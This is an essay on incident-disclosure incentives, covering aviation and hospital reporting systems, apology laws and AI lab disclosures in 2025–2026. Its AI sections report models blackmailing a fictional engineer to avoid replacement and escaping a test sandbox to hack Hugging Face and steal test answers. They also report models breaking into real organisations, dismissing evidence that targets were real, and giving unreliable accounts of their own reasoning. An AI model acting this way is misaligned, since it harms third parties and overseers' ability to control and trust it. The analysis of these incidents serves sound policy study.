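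SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how Danish law makes it risky for air traffic controllers to stay silent. If a controller's mistake brings two aircraft too close together, the pilots must report it as well. Their report cannot incriminate the controller as long as the controller also reports the event within 72 hours. A controller who says nothing loses this immunity, and someone else has probably already reported the mistake. The law therefore discourages hiding mistakes and protects people who report them, without needing a very large fine.

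The reports also led to action. Analysts noticed many cases of private pilots straying onto runways, most of them at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a campaign, and such cases fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, according to Christensen's figures. Reduced reporting by private pilots is unlikely to explain a fall this large, because controllers also see aircraft on runways and must report them.

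In the Netherlands, by contrast, the authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. FlightGlobal presents what then happened to incident reporting at the Dutch air traffic control agency as evidence that punishment teaches people to stay quiet.

### Reports that are too convenient

The number of reports also doesn't show whether they are true. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) followed an unnamed organisation with 1,400 staff, 400 of them in front-line safety work, for two years. At first, employees had to report incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder or retraining. Employees reported readily because they knew colleagues would otherwise expose them. But they often confessed to a simple personal error to end the inquiry, and managers were happy to accept it. One employee admitted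 telling a false version of events that the manager had encouraged.

About six months into the study, the organisation let employees report instead to a safety team of fellow operators, which kept reporters' names confidential. The number of reports rose, and the reports became more detailed and relevant. Investigators began to find causes in working conditions that the earlier confessions had hidden. When the researchers asked why people were more willing to report, employees mainly said that they could now make a difference, rather than that they no longer faced punishment.

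The study covers one organisation, and the researchers were closely involved in setting up the new team, so interviewees may have wanted to please them. The organisation also changed, at the same time, who received the reports, who investigated them and whether names were confidential. Still, the finding is a warning about mandates that get high compliance, because an employee can satisfy the rule with a statement that protects the employee but gives the reader no useful information. An author can do the same by writing that AI "assisted" with a paper.

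### Hospitals that admit errors

Patients have the strongest claim to hear about a medical error, but they can also sue, so hospitals have had a financial reason to say as little as possible. Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has instead told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared legal claims before and after the change, from 1995 to 2007.

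New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, although hospitals had feared that honesty would bring many more claims. The health system also resolved claims faster and spent less on them.

Comparing one institution with its own past cannot establish that the programme caused the fall in claims. Claims were declining across Michigan in the later years of the study, and the health system employs its doctors and insures itself, which makes a single policy of admitting fault much easier to run. But Goldenberg and Briones, who summarised the study for hospital doctors, note that the health system's costs and resolution times also compared well with those of 20 physician insurers, so a general trend is less likely to explain the whole fall. HealthLeaders quotes a modest conclusion from the study, that a hospital can run such a programme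 "without increasing liability claims and costs".

Kachalia and other researchers later compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with trends at hospitals that did not. The results, published in Health Affairs in 2018, were weaker but more convincing. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals, most other measures did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse. The hospitals had chosen to take part, so a reluctant hospital under a mandate might fare differently.

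Neither study reports how many errors patients heard about. A hospital that hid its errors well would also receive few claims, because patients seldom sue over a mistake they don't know about. Low claim rates are reassuring about the legal risk of disclosure only if the hospital does disclose its errors.

### Apologies without protection

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more freely and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that the laws increased malpractice risk overall. They raised both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who do not perform surgery, but had neither effect for surgeons.

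McMichael and colleagues say the result for non-surgeons is consistent with doctors knowing more than their patients. A patient who wakes from an operation with a new injury already suspects a mistake, but one whose doctor missed a diagnosis may learn of the mistake only from the apology. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still look for other evidence. McMichael (2020) found in *Insuring Apologies* that the laws also raised doctors' insurance premiums by 10 to 16 per cent, or about $5,000 a year for surgeons and $7,200 for obstetricians.

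These studies observe laws, not apologies, so the doctors who apologised may not be the ones patients sued. States also choose when to pass such laws, and some may have acted because malpractice costs were already a problem. But the results seriously challenge the view that a little legal protection is enough to make honesty safe.

The extra lawsuits do not show that the laws backfired on patients. If an apology revealed a doctor's mistake and the injured patient won compensation, the apology gave that patient useful information. The lawsuits penalise doctors, but much of that penalty may be fair. The danger is that doctors who see colleagues sued after apologising have a good reason to stay silent.

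### Where protection ends

One objection to all these arrangements is that they protect negligent people. A pilot who nearly causes a collision can file a report and keep their licence, and a passenger might reasonably want that pilot punished. The American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners that GAIN Working Group E quotes, argues that the threat of punishment gives people another reason to take care. Other lawyers reply that negligent people are by definition unaware of the risk they are taking, so the threat cannot deter them.

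Neither argument settles the matter. Nobody decides to misread an altitude, but people do decide to fly when exhausted or to skip a checklist, and punishment might affect those decisions. The GAIN guide describes two tests meant to separate these cases. The first is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. The second is whether a competent colleague with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual is pointless, because the next person will probably do it too.

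The reporting systems' rules include limits of this kind. NASA's system protects only inadvertent violations, and the FAA can still act against a pilot who turns out to be incompetent. Denmark excludes sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. If a report shows that the reporter's skills have declined, Danish investigators may also identify the reporter to managers, and the employer can require retraining. The deadlines of 10 days and 72 hours prevent people from waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

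Both systems exclude accidents, which fits poorly with the idea of judging conduct rather than its result. If two pilots make the same slip and one has the bad luck to crash, only the other gets protection. The rule still makes practical sense because accidents are hard to hide and a separate body investigates them with its own powers, so the authorities don't need to offer immunity to find out about them.

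The state also gives up fewer punishments by protecting people who report than it seems to, because immunity mostly covers mistakes that the authorities would otherwise never have heard about. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers reported about 15 events a year, so the state had few admissions to prosecute.

Because of these limits, a reporter must guess in advance whether a mistake will qualify for protection. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the transportation safety board agreed that an airman's conduct was not deliberate, but refused the waiver because it was not inadvertent either. A pilot who reads about such a case may decide that filing a report is not worth the risk, even though the report still can't be used as evidence.

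### What the systems share, and whether they need a crowd

| System | Who learns the name | What the speaker avoids | What the speaker still risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | NASA, until it returns the strip | A fine or suspension | Penalties for deliberate acts, crimes, accidents and incompetence |
| Denmark since 2001 | Incident investigators | Prosecution and discipline | Penalties for sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse and accidents |
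| Michigan's programme | The patient | In many cases, a lawsuit | A claim, if the patient refuses the offer |
| Apology laws | The patient | Having the apology used in court | A lawsuit that relies on other evidence |

The systems that appear to work leave individuals worse off if they stay silent than if they report. The aviation systems keep the reporter's name from anyone who could punish them. Michigan's programme gives patients a full account, and the institution takes on the cost. Apology laws do neither, because they encourage a doctor to inform the one person with a reason to sue and then block only one piece of evidence.

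The aviation systems also set a short deadline, keep the people who collect reports separate from those who impose penalties, and tell reporters what came of their reports. Danish controllers hear back when investigators receive a report and again when they finish analysing it. This feedback may matter as much as immunity, judging by the employees who reported more because they could make a difference. Trust builds slowly, however. The FAA wrote in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had ever occurred under NASA's management, a record that a new body would not have.

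NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year, so it can remove a reporter's name and be fairly sure that nobody will guess it. The volume also lets analysts find patterns that no single reporter could see. Denmark's system works with far fewer people because it relies on legally enforced confidentiality. Its investigators know who made each report, and the law punishes them if they tell anyone. Denmark's model is more relevant where only a few parties could have written a report, as with AI incident-reporting laws that cover a handful of frontier labs.

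A reporting system can also be useful before it has many reporters. If the crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 had been able to warn other airlines, one report might have saved the TWA flight.

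## What happened when AI companies disclosed incidents and dangerous capabilities

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4 along with a system card, a public document describing the company's tests of the model and their results. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to accept being replaced or threaten the engineer. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

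TechCrunch and the BBC put the blackmail in their headlines. The next month Anthropic ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in 80 per cent. The behaviour was common across the industry, but the first headlines named only Anthropic, which had looked for it and published the result. Another lab could have avoided such headlines by never running the test.

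The company and the engineer in that test were fictional, so nobody was harmed. In the summer of 2026, two labs had to decide what to say about real break-ins.

### Two disclosures in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it. They had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

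OpenAI said its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but did not say when. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing what had happened, so OpenAI could not count on secrecy. The hiding rule from the economic models depends on the chance of exposure, which was high here, so even a purely self-interested lab might well have disclosed the incident.

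Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises that a partner firm had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had a better chance than OpenAI of keeping its incidents secret, since the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

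The hiding rule gives a lab in that position little reason to disclose. But the victims could not repair the damage unless Anthropic told them, and after that it no longer controlled whether the incidents stayed secret. The partner firm, Irregular, also knew. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that British and European law would typically require a company to notify regulators of a data breach like the worst of the three. Anthropic's report is still the better evidence that a lab will volunteer bad news, because nobody outside was looking for the incidents.

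### One report prompts another

Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its review, praised OpenAI for publishing, and urged other labs to search their own records. *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, a sceptical commentary from the technology advisory firm Constellation Research, argues that Anthropic would not have known about its own incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

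A lab that learns how a rival's test went wrong knows what to search for, a benefit of disclosure that experiments on labels cannot capture. A teacher who learns that one student used a chatbot gains no way of finding other cases. The disclosure also changed what a lab's silence could mean. In Dye's model, silence is safe when the audience cannot tell whether the silent party has anything to disclose. After 21 July, outsiders knew that labs' stored test records might contain unnoticed break-ins, so a silent lab had either not looked, found nothing, or found something and kept quiet.

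On 28 July OpenAI added to its earlier disclosures, saying that its models had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own exercises.

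In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found that its July search had missed some test runs with internet access. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic published this correction and a longer analysis on 9 September, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026).

In its September analysis, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was genuine, the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.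 Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the model said about its own beliefs, and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

The Record had raised this problem in July, noting that Anthropic's own research had found models' stated reasoning to be unreliable. The first account was therefore hasty and flattering to the company, as one would expect when the discloser writes the report. Anthropic corrected it, which brought a second round of coverage. The correction did not fully reach readers, since Stan's article on the new report still said that the model had believed the false information about its surroundings.

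### A lab that never looks reports nothing

Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September it ran a much wider search of about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million of these records for Claude to review.

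| Search | Records covered | Affected runs known afterwards | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| A lab that has not searched | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The incident rate fell because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of records in which a break-in was never likely, not because its models had improved. People could quote whichever rate suited their view of the company. The more useful finding is that a search about 3,400 times as large found no further incident of similar severity, which suggests that few remain. This evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic's own model did the reviewing and the earlier search had also seemed thorough.

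Suppose a second lab has incidents as often as Anthropic's July review implied, one in every 47,000 runs, but checks only 10,000 runs. It would have about a four in five chance of finding none. It could then truthfully announce that a review had found no incidents, and most readers would think it safer than Anthropic. The lab in the bottom row of the table looks just as safe and has spent nothing on checking. The number of aviation reports is ambiguous too, but pilots usually know about their mistakes without searching for them.

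The problem became public on 26 September, when Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Some were failed attempts to get round restrictions, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have caused real harm. "Incident" here means any step that an outside evaluator would find problematic, which covers far more than breaking into a company, so the figure does not contradict Anthropic's count of four.

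Mills explains the total partly by the number of tests that labs run. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, a lab would reach 10,000 attempts after about 670,000 runs. But the model could not complete the tasks in those experiments without leaving, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary testing. The large total may have more to do with how many kinds of misbehaviour the investigators counted than with the number of tests.

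### Which costs came from disclosure

OpenAI faced many official actions in 2026, and Anthropic faced fewer. The table lists the main ones in order, with what prompted or supported each.

| Date | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | Florida sues OpenAI | The design and marketing of ChatGPT |
| Before 21 July | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins to investigate AI labs | Possible safety risks to consumers |
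| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Cites the Hugging Face breach, but the draft is dated 13 July |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | The breach, as publicly described |
| August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | The breach |
| September | A Senate subcommittee opens an inquiry into OpenAI | OpenAI's own investigation of the breach |
| 28 September | Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI | OpenAI's accounts of several incidents, and the Axios story |
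| 29 September | A public interest law group sues OpenAI | The breach |
| 14 October | FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Seeks records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
| November | California sues OpenAI | The breach and the testing behind it |

The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would have investigated OpenAI even if the company had disclosed nothing. The investigation became public on 30 September, after two months of disclosures, but Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it began before OpenAI's disclosure, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, date it before the incident itself.

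The disclosures probably shaped what the FTC asked for. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, the subpoenas ran to more than 50 pages each and sought documents about security incidents, and the agency planned to make top AI executives testify about their products. OpenAI said it would cooperate. The agency is also investigating METR, an outside group that labs invite to check their claims.

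The Senate inquiry is the clearest case of a lab facing consequences for its own disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley wrote that he was opening it in response to OpenAI's published findings about the breach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and complained that the published report "redacted many important details". He sent 16 questions and asked for a wide range of internal documents.

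Florida had been suing OpenAI since June over how it designed and sold ChatGPT. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, citing the Axios story and incidents that OpenAI had itself disclosed (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). It also raised the privacy of children under 13, which was unrelated to the hacking. The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). A lawyer advising another lab would notice how readily the state treated a safety disclosure as an admission.

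The other state actions rest on the breach itself. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that "facts already in the public record" suggested it might have broken the law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These actions punish conduct, so if OpenAI tested carelessly, the penalty is fair and none of it is stigma.

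Even a fair penalty can give a lab a reason to hide, because the loss from disclosure in the hiding rule includes every lawsuit that an admission makes possible, deserved or not. The same thing happened on a smaller scale under American apology laws, where doctors who apologized gave patients a reason to look for other evidence. The states could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had told them its models had done it. This example is limited evidence, though, since Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack anyway.

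Anthropic is the most useful comparison, and so far it has faced much milder consequences than OpenAI. Florida, California and the law group all sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, although Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations' systems. Officials may have given Anthropic some credit for finding its incidents and reporting them unprompted. They may also have judged the incidents less serious, because Anthropic's models went through an open connection while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to get out. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported OpenAI's complaint that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". The two companies' incidents differ too much for this comparison to show which explanation is right.

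The labs chose some of the setbacks themselves. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for tighter controls, and by late September it had paused training of its most capable models and halted the release of one called GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. The labs took these steps because of the incidents and the risks they revealed, and a regulator would want them to do so whether or not they published anything.

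### Praise, mockery and suspicion

The warmest responses came from organisations that worked with the labs. Hugging Face's chief executive said he was sure there had been no malicious intent and thanked OpenAI for its help. Irregular told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Both organisations had reasons to stay on good terms with the labs, although Hugging Face was also the victim in its case.

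Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that within three days of OpenAI's first post, Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, was calling on the company to share far more details. A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page account, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own post. Although OpenAI's short disclosure drew complaints about its length, a longer one brought a Senate inquiry.

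Headlines simplified the labs' careful wording. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), is accurate but leaves out the mistaken internet connection. Axios corrected its story because, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped from anything. Willison (2026) responded to the report by saying that this was turning into "something of a pattern". Anthropic's incidents were older than OpenAI's, so part of the pattern had existed for months before anyone checked for such incidents.

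Constellation Research thought the report might be marketing. It objected that Anthropic had contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's and stressed that its newest model had stopped once it realised the target was real. Its analysts joked that labs now seemed to need a hacking incident to look impressive. The September analysis partly supported their suspicion. When Anthropic reran that incident from different points, the newest model kept attacking in most cases, so the restraint Anthropic had highlighted in July may have been luck. But the same analysis also included results that make poor marketing. In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

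Critics also suspect labs of publicising danger to win regulation that keeps smaller rivals out. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. According to Walker, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson similarly said in 2026 that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat". Labs did use the incidents to argue for rules. Mills reports that executives called for slower development and stronger regulation after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's September analysis argues for pacing AI development.

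A company can profit from a true statement, though, and the suspicion that labs exaggerate the danger of their models is no reason to doubt facts that outsiders confirmed. Hugging Face had found and announced its own break-in before OpenAI spoke. The suspicion still adds to the penalty for disclosure. Ferguson thinks labs exaggerate, while his agency investigates whether the models are dangerous, so a lab that admits an incident risks being blamed both for exaggerating and for having a dangerous model.

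### Customers and public trust

The reactions on record come almost entirely from officials, lawyers, journalists and business partners. Constellation Research advised its corporate readers not to share Anthropic's "cautious optimism", but that doesn't show that any of them cancelled a contract. The partners with the most reason to leave stayed. Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that gives selected security teams access to its models' hacking abilities, and Irregular kept working with Anthropic.

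Sales would be hard to interpret because Anthropic released new models in the same months as its reports, and a better model could hide the loss of customers over an incident. The publicity also covered the whole industry, so buyers may have grown warier of AI in general, as with GM cereal and doctors' payments, and labs that disclosed nothing may have lost sales too. Measuring a report's effect on sales would require comparing what similar customers bought before and after it, and customers who had heard of it with those who had not.

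The GM research also gives reason not to assume a large effect, since the penalty predicted from surveys did not show up in cereal sales. A company that uses an AI model to write software may dislike reading about break-ins during tests but still keep the model, especially since the published incidents happened with the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

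### Publishing what a model can do

Disclosing a dangerous capability has a less predictable effect than reporting an incident, because the capability can also be a selling point. OpenAI rates its models on its own risk scale, whose top level is "Critical". A "Critical" rating for hacking commits the company to stronger protections even while it is developing the model. Regulators can learn from the rating what to worry about, and a security firm can learn that the model is very good at finding flaws.

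A company's claim that its model has dangerous capabilities is harder to dismiss as boasting when outside tests support it. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the breach, were increasingly able to sustain long, complex hacking operations. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied these abilities carried over to the real world, so it was disclosing a dangerous capability as well as an incident.

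Rates of misbehaviour have less commercial appeal and are easier to misuse. The 84 per cent for blackmail, the 80 per cent for Mythos 5 and the 1.5 per cent for Opus 5.5 come from three different tests, so they do not form a trend. Each lab also chooses its own tests, so a lab that designs easy scenarios can publish lower rates than one that designs hard scenarios, as Anthropic did, even if its model is no safer. A fair comparison between labs requires running the same test on their models, as the second blackmail experiment did.

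Whether AI labs disclose more than they used to depends on the kind of information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about topics such as training data, computing power and how their models are used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so some of the fall reflects a harder test and a different group of companies. The researchers nevertheless concluded that earlier progress had reversed.

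The index predates the incidents of 2026 and mostly measures other things. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about their models' failures, and Anthropic has promised a regular process for reporting what it learns, with criteria for what to report and when. Labs may be becoming more open about accidents, which outsiders increasingly ask about, while still disclosing little about training data, where disclosure helps competitors and invites copyright claims.

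IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM sells fairly small models to businesses that value documentation, and it has few alarming capabilities to disclose, so it risks little by being open. The leading labs scored in the middle. The compilers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a top one. That fits the events of 2026, when the two labs that published the most about their incidents received the FTC's first subpoenas, although their size would have drawn attention anyway.

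Anthropic could test xAI's model without asking xAI for anything, so a low score did not keep the model out of the blackmail results. But outsiders do not have that kind of access to a lab's records of its internal tests.

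## Rules that could make disclosure safer for AI companies than silence

Regulators therefore depend on labs to report break-ins that happen during internal tests. California already requires some reports of this kind, and a bill in Congress would require more. Both the California law and the bill include protections for labs' secrets, but neither bars officials from using a report against the lab that sent it.

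### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident: theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model dangerously deceiving its developer outside a test.

None of these clearly covers the July 2026 break-ins, which injured nobody. Mills reported in September that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. California therefore probably did not require the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

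Developers usually have 15 days to report a qualifying event, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so a company that found a lab's model on its servers could report the lab.

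California keeps these reports from the public. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The section does not stop these recipients from opening an investigation based on a report. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

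### Europe, New York and Washington

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps providers comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline would probably apply to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even though nobody was hurt.

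New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would also allow 72 hours. It was in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Largest fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
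| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, though the code is voluntary | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's four kinds of incident but does not require death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four now require no harm, and that an earlier draft allowed 15 days for reporting. However, the bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control". Anthropic first described its incidents as a model attacking real companies because it believed it was in an exercise, and a lab could argue that such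 a model was never out of control.

If Congress passed the bill, it would override SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A lab would then have one American reporting duty instead of several. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate, narrower bill from June, would also send reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

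The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had worked with companies on a framework for reviewing models before release but declined to publish it. A month later, Mills found that the framework had no standard for reporting incidents to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. An outside evaluator may notice an incident, so the pledge could raise the chance that incidents are exposed.

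### One break-in under three sets of rules

Suppose that during an internal test a lab's model uses a leaked password to enter a supplier's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the supplier hasn't noticed. The lab expects that disclosing the break-in publicly would cost it $40 million in legal fees, settlements and delayed sales. It sees a 10 per cent chance that someone else will reveal the break-in if it stays silent, in which case it would lose $100 million because it would also have to explain its silence.

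The table applies the hiding rule from the economic models to a lab that cares only about money. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Rules | Cost of reporting | Fine for hiding | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice | Chance of exposure that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 40 | 0 | 10 | Hide | 40% |
| SB 53, if the break-in qualified | 15 | 1 | 10.1 | Hide | 15% |
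| Safe harbour and a heavy fine | 5 | 100 | 20 | Report | 2.5% |

Under SB 53 as written, the California lab doesn't have to report the break-in because nobody was hurt, so the first row applies to it. The second row assumes the lab does have to report it, perhaps because the model also deceived its overseers. Filing confidentially then spares the lab publicity, but officials can still act on the report, so I put the cost of reporting at 15. The state's fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding.

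In the third row, the law bars officials and private plaintiffs from using the report against the lab, so reporting costs the lab only the investigation of the break-in and the supplier's compensation. This safe harbour matters more than the fine here. It is enough on its own to make the lab report, because hiding costs an expected $10 million and reporting costs $5 million. If the law has only the fine, the lab hides, because hiding costs an expected $20 million and reporting costs $40 million. The fine would have to reach $300 million to work alone. If the authorities impose the maximum, the European fine reaches that amount for a lab with annual turnover of $10 billion, and the FRONTIER Act's daily fine reaches it after 300 days.

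These amounts are invented, and the result depends on the chance of exposure. If that chance were 40 per cent or more, the lab would disclose even without a rule.

The calculation also applies only if the lab knows about the break-in, and the legal deadlines have a similar limit. California's 15 days run from discovery, and the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours run from when the lab has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A lab can avoid triggering either deadline by not searching its records, and a larger fine for hiding a break-in gives it more reason not to search.

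### A form that shows how hard a lab looked

The simplest improvement is to give every lab the same disclosure duty and the same form. When only some labs report, the public blames them for problems that their rivals may share, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail test. A common duty should reduce that unfair part of the penalty. The GM label offers some support, since it appeared on most cereal boxes and did not measurably reduce any maker's sales, though it gave buyers no reason to fear a break-in, as an AI lab's disclosure might.

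A reporting duty that applies to every lab needs a shared definition of what to report, which is hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. If the term is vague, a cautious lab will report events that a bolder lab does not, and will look more dangerous as a result.

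The form should also ask how thoroughly the lab searched for incidents. California's form does not, and neither does the list of contents in the FRONTIER Act, although the bill would let the Commerce Department add questions by regulation. A regulator could ask how many test runs could have produced an incident, how many of those the lab checked, and how many fake incidents planted in the records the search caught.

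Suppose two labs each ran 100,000 tests and each report two incidents. The first checked every run and caught nine of ten planted incidents, so its true total is probably just over two. The second checked a tenth of its runs and caught five of ten. If the unchecked runs resemble the checked ones, its total is about 40. Anyone who compared only the counts would think the labs equally safe. Both estimates are rough because there are so few incidents, but they at least suggest that the second lab had more.

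Anthropic's July search shows why the number of records is not enough. The search relied on an AI agent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and it missed some test runs with internet access. A planted incident among those runs would have exposed the gap.

Labs may object that the number and type of their test runs reveal how they train models. A regulator can keep those figures confidential. Stopping a lab from padding the total with harmless runs is harder, so the rules would have to specify which tests count. Incidents planted to test a lab's search may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the search look more effective than it is.

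### Why removing names works better for pilots

California's annual totals will leave out names, but that hides much less among a handful of labs than among NASA's many thousands of reports. If five labs fall under a law and the summary mentions two incidents, readers cannot tell which labs had them and may suspect all five, so labs with no incidents share the blame. If the summary adds useful detail, such as an escape through an unknown software flaw followed by an attack on a platform for sharing models, anyone who follows the industry will recognize the lab.

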